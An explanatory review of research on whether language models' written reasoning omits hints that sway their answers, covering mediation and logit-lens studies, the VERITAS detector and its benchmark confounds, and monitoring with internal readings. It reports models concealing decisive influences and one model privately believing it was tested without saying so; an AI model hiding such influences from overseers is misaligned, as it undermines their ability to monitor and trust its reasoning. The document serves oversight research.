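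These rates depend on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, a language model with 20 billion parameters, against their own reading of 100 texts. The error rates they report imply that they found about 16 texts that mentioned the hint and the judge found about 14, but only five texts were in both groups. The judge's overall frequency was therefore roughly right, but it mislabelled most of the texts that did mention the hint.

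Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint, since almost any change to a prompt alters a few answers. In those cases, the reasoning has no influence from the hint to leave out. With the black squares, Gemma 3 4B switched to the hinted option on only 69 of 2,376 science questions. Counting switches to options the hint did not favour would show how many to expect by chance.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

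Most users of the test count an omission as unfaithfulness, but Zaman and Srivastava call it incompleteness. They argue that any text has to compress a computation spread across the whole network, and that the test measures only whether a model reports one known influence. Apart from the choice of term, their experiments also examine whether the reasoning contributed to the answer despite the omission.

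Reasoning text that omitted a hint often still affected the answer. When text that left out the professor hint was replaced with an ellipsis, Gemma's answer changed on 531 of 1,181 science questions. But with the metadata hint, Llama 3.3 70B kept its answer on all 188 StrategyQA questions tested. A changed answer shows that the answer depended on the text, but the text may still have left out the decisive factor.

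Another test is to train the model to make one written step less likely, then ask the question again without any written reasoning. If the answer changes for any step, the whole text counts as faithful. This favours long texts, because the procedure allows accidental changes to up to 5% of unrelated answers. If these changes were independent, a six-step text could pass by accident up to 26% of the time.

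Zaman and Srivastava also examined whether a model that omits the hint once would mention it on another attempt. They sampled 128 texts per question. If $n$ of these led to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mentioned the hint, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen texts include at least one mention is

$$\mathrm{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With $n = 32$ and $c = 4$, the measure is 12.5% for one text and 95% for 16. Gemma's average under the professor hint reached almost 0.9 at 16 texts, but in the smaller models the measure hardly rose for the metadata or black-squares hints. They interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, and argue that if mentions were merely random, the measure would have risen similarly for every hint.

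Different rates of mention are enough to explain the different curves. On the science questions, the judge found a mention in 17% of Gemma's switches under the professor hint and 0.4% under the metadata hint. If those rates applied to every question, a set of 16 texts would include at least one mention 95% of the time under the professor hint and 7% under the metadata hint. The judge's errors also add up across texts. In the manual check, it wrongly found a mention in 11% of texts, and at that rate it would find at least one in about 84% of sets of 16 that contain none. It probably made fewer such errors under the metadata hint, since that curve is flat. In any case, a mention in one text doesn't help someone who reads only a different one.

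Their causal mediation analysis is more informative, because it separates the hint's direct effect from the part that passes through the text. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning the model then writes. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\big], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\big]$$

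Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 with the original question and reasoning, 0.35 when the researcher adds only the hint, and 0.45 when the researcher changes only the reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.40. Under the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three smaller models on every dataset, even though none of the reasoning mentioned the hint. The direct effect was usually the larger of the two under the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was usually larger under the black-squares hint. In Qwen3 32B, the reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

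Part of the indirect effect may be simple copying, because reasoning written under a hint often states the hinted answer. Deleting those statements first would show how much the arguments themselves contribute. Some of the arguments were clearly slanted towards the hinted answer. In one text, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. A reader could notice that this argument is strained, but could not tell from it that a hint was responsible. For someone who monitors models for improper influences, this omission is the important failure, whether or not one calls the text unfaithful.

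### Where an unmentioned hint surfaces

Zaman and Srivastava then looked for the missing hint inside the network. They took texts that contained no hint words, such as "Stanford" or "professor", and applied the logit lens to the vector $z_\ell$ that attention adds at each layer:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(z_\ell)$$

This reading shows the information a layer's attention has just brought in from other tokens, whereas a reading of the residual stream would also include everything from earlier layers. They searched for positions where a hint word ranked in the top five at any layer and examined the nine tokens around each position.

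The hint words tended to surface in five kinds of place:

- near the word "answer" within the reasoning;
- in the phrase that asks for the final prediction;
- at contrasts such as "however";
- at phrases that refer back, such as "considering these";
- at the numbers that introduce new steps.

They find the last of these most intriguing because it suggests the hint may shape the explanation from the start of a step, not only when the model is about to answer.

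In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the hint words' scores usually peaked twice between layers 20 and 25. The scores peaked only once in Llama 3 8B with the metadata hint, and in Qwen3 32B with the professor and metadata hints. In Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B, the pattern varied with the task and the hint. There is therefore no single layer where a monitor could look for the hint in every model.

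A hint word in the readings also does not show that the hint affected the answer. "Professor" is in the prompt, and a lens often shows words from the prompt even if the model does not use them. The search kept only positions where a hint word ranked highly somewhere, so it was bound to find peaks. Running the same search on questions where the hint was present but did not change the model's answer would provide a baseline.

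The lens can also miss a powerful hint. Metadata moved Gemma to the hinted option on 2,282 of 2,376 questions in one science dataset and 488 of 500 in another, OpenbookQA, but Zaman and Srivastava found none of the five patterns for this hint on either dataset.

### How VERITAS classifies a text

A search for "professor" works only if the analyst already knows about the professor. VERITAS, a Jacobian-lens classifier from Wang and colleagues, is meant to detect unfaithful reasoning even when the analyst doesn't know what the reasoning leaves out.

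They feed a question and a finished chain of thought to a model in one forward pass. Averaging the vectors within five equal phases of the text gives one vector $\bar h_{\ell,p}$ for each layer $\ell$ and phase $p$. On a separate set of questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful text, they compute the average difference:

$$\Delta_{\ell,p} = \mathrm{mean}\big(\bar h^{\text{faithful}}_{\ell,p} - \bar h^{\text{unfaithful}}_{\ell,p}\big)$$

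The next step is to translate this difference into words. Each of 2,048 candidate words $w$ has a Jacobian-lens direction $j_{\ell,w}$, which makes the model more likely to write that word. Wang and colleagues score each word by how closely its direction matches the difference, $s_{\ell,p,w} = \cos(j_{\ell,w}, \Delta_{\ell,p})$, and keep the few with the highest scores at each layer and phase (the paper gives both five and eight as the number).

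For a new text, they measure how closely its vectors align with the directions of the chosen words, $r_{\ell,p,w} = \cos(\bar h_{\ell,p}, j_{\ell,w})$. They summarise these alignments in three ways:

- The Map gives the average alignment at each layer and phase, with more weight on words that have a higher $s$. It records where in the network and the text the evidence appears.
- The Profile gives each word's average alignment over the layers and phases that selected it, so it records which words are responsible.
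- The Dynamics record whether the alignments keep changing in the same direction from one layer to the next, and from one phase to the next.

If $r_{\ell,p}$ lists the alignments with all the words, the Dynamics across layers are

$$\cos\big(r_{\ell,p} - r_{\ell-1,p},\; r_{\ell-1,p} - r_{\ell-2,p}\big)$$

If the alignments of two words change by (0.1, 0) between two layers, a further change of (0.1, 0) gives a value of 1, a change of (0, 0.1) gives 0, and the opposite change, (−0.1, 0), gives −1.

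A logistic regression then combines all the features $x$ into a probability that the text is faithful, $\sigma(\beta_0 + \beta \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that its success would depend mainly on the features. It still uses many features, 554 for the Qwen3 model.

They tested it on two benchmarks. BonaFide, by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, consists of responses to misleading hints. The other is the collection that Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *FaithCoT-Bench*, which covers algebra (AQuA), logic (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and difficult biomedical questions (HLE-Bio). The last two columns give VERITAS's balanced accuracy with each model:

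| Dataset | Texts | Labelled unfaithful | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 1,016 | 889 | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| AQuA | 354 | 81 | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| LogiQA | 400 | 127 | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| TruthfulQA | 389 | 109 | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| HLE-Bio | 161 | 65 | 0.641 | 0.621 |

The average over both models is about 0.74. Methods that use the model's output probabilities averaged 0.61, and methods that judge the text averaged 0.53, barely better than guessing.

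The text methods' low scores are little evidence of what a good reader could detect, because the methods were only a measure of fluency and a language-model judge with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues found the reverse order in their own comparison on FaithCoT-Bench, with language-model judges best and methods based on output probabilities worst. VERITAS's scores are also slightly inflated, because Wang and colleagues report the best-scoring combination of settings for each case. In their sensitivity tests, the Qwen3 average on FaithCoT-Bench was 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 in the table.

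VERITAS does worst on HLE-Bio, where the sample is also small. Its score of 0.641 on 161 texts would be compatible with a true value between about 0.57 and 0.72 if the texts were independent. They come from only 41 questions, so the range is probably wider. A small model that can't follow the biology may also be unable to tell a real derivation from an invented one. The lens may add some error too, because VERITAS uses the original version, whose average includes very noisy token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

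### What the labels measure

A detector trained on labels learns whatever distinguishes the labelled texts. BonaFide includes only texts whose final answer follows the hint. A text is labelled faithful if it states that the answer relies on the hint, and unfaithful if it doesn't or if it attributes the answer to an invented source. The label therefore depends on the content of the text, and a careful reader who knew the hint could assign it without looking inside the model.

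This may be all that VERITAS detects on BonaFide. The words that best marked faithful texts included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess", which a model would naturally represent when discussing information in its prompt. In the Qwen3 model, alignment with the chosen words peaked around layers 22 and 23 of 36 for faithful texts and near layer 17 for unfaithful ones. This difference could come from how the network processes a written acknowledgement, so it does not necessarily reveal an influence that the text omits.

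Two experts on language-model reasoning labelled the chains of thought in FaithCoT-Bench. The experts could not observe the model's internal reasoning, so Shen and colleagues had them look for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common were skipped steps (24% of the unfaithful cases) and selective explanation (20%). The experts also labelled some texts as rationalisations of an answer the model already had, which is very hard to establish from the text alone. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it was measured after they had discussed their differences and discarded the cases they couldn't settle, so it overstates how often they would agree independently.

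The labels are also related to whether the answer is right. The experts judged 204 of 393 texts with wrong answers to be unfaithful, compared with 185 of 790 with correct answers. A detector that knew only whether the answer was correct, and called every text with a wrong answer unfaithful, would have a balanced accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{204}{389} + \tfrac{605}{794}\right) \approx 0.64$$

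That is closer to VERITAS's average of about 0.71 on these four datasets than to chance. Probes can predict correctness from internal vectors, so VERITAS might partly be doing the same. Shen and colleagues stress that a text can faithfully report mistaken reasoning.

Style is another possible cue. Comparing texts on the same question removes differences in topic, but FaithCoT-Bench has about four texts per question, from four different models, so the compared texts presumably often differ in model style. The experts judged some models unfaithful more often than others, so recognizing which model wrote a text would help predict their judgments.

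More seriously, the vectors usually don't come from the model that wrote the text. Wang and colleagues ran every text through Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, including texts written by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The vectors therefore show how a small model processes those texts, not what happened inside the models that wrote them. On FaithCoT-Bench, Llama had written roughly a quarter of the texts and the Qwen3 model none, yet VERITAS did slightly better with vectors from the Qwen3 model (0.72 against 0.70). One would expect it to do better with Llama if it depended on traces of the original computation, so most of what it uses is probably available in the text itself.

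The transfer tests don't rule this out. A classifier trained on one of the four datasets and tested on another kept 88% to 90% of the balanced accuracy of one trained on the target dataset. Because guessing already scores 0.5, those percentages overstate how much of the advantage over guessing transfers. A fall from 0.72 to 0.64 keeps 89% of the score but loses more than a third of that advantage. The four datasets also share writers and annotators, so a classifier that relies on cues from either could still score well on another dataset.

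Holding out all the texts by one model would show whether the classifier relies on style. A better benchmark would include only texts that never mention the hint, so that the label could not be inferred from an acknowledgement. It would label each text by whether removing the hint changes the model's answer, and researchers would read the vectors of the model that wrote the text. Shen and colleagues plan to check their visible signs against the models' internal states, which would at least show how far the existing labels can be trusted.

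### Use in monitoring

Developers have started to use internal readings without waiting for better benchmarks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic was running production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text. Its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Lindsey says the work is urgent because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

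*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one translation method, the natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the language model. One copy learns to describe an internal vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description. A pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used the method and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The vectors came from the audited model itself, which avoids VERITAS's problem with second-hand readings. But training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the vector, and a partly false description might do that well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore corroborated their findings with independent methods.

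According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. Even a detector that didn't degrade would raise many false alarms if concealment were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts conceal an important influence, and that a detector classifies 74% of each kind correctly, in line with VERITAS's average. It would catch 74 of the 100 but also flag 2,574 texts that did not conceal one, so only about one flag in 36 would be correct. A developer could use the flags to decide which requests to rerun without the suspected influence, but a flag could not establish that the original reasoning had concealed anything.
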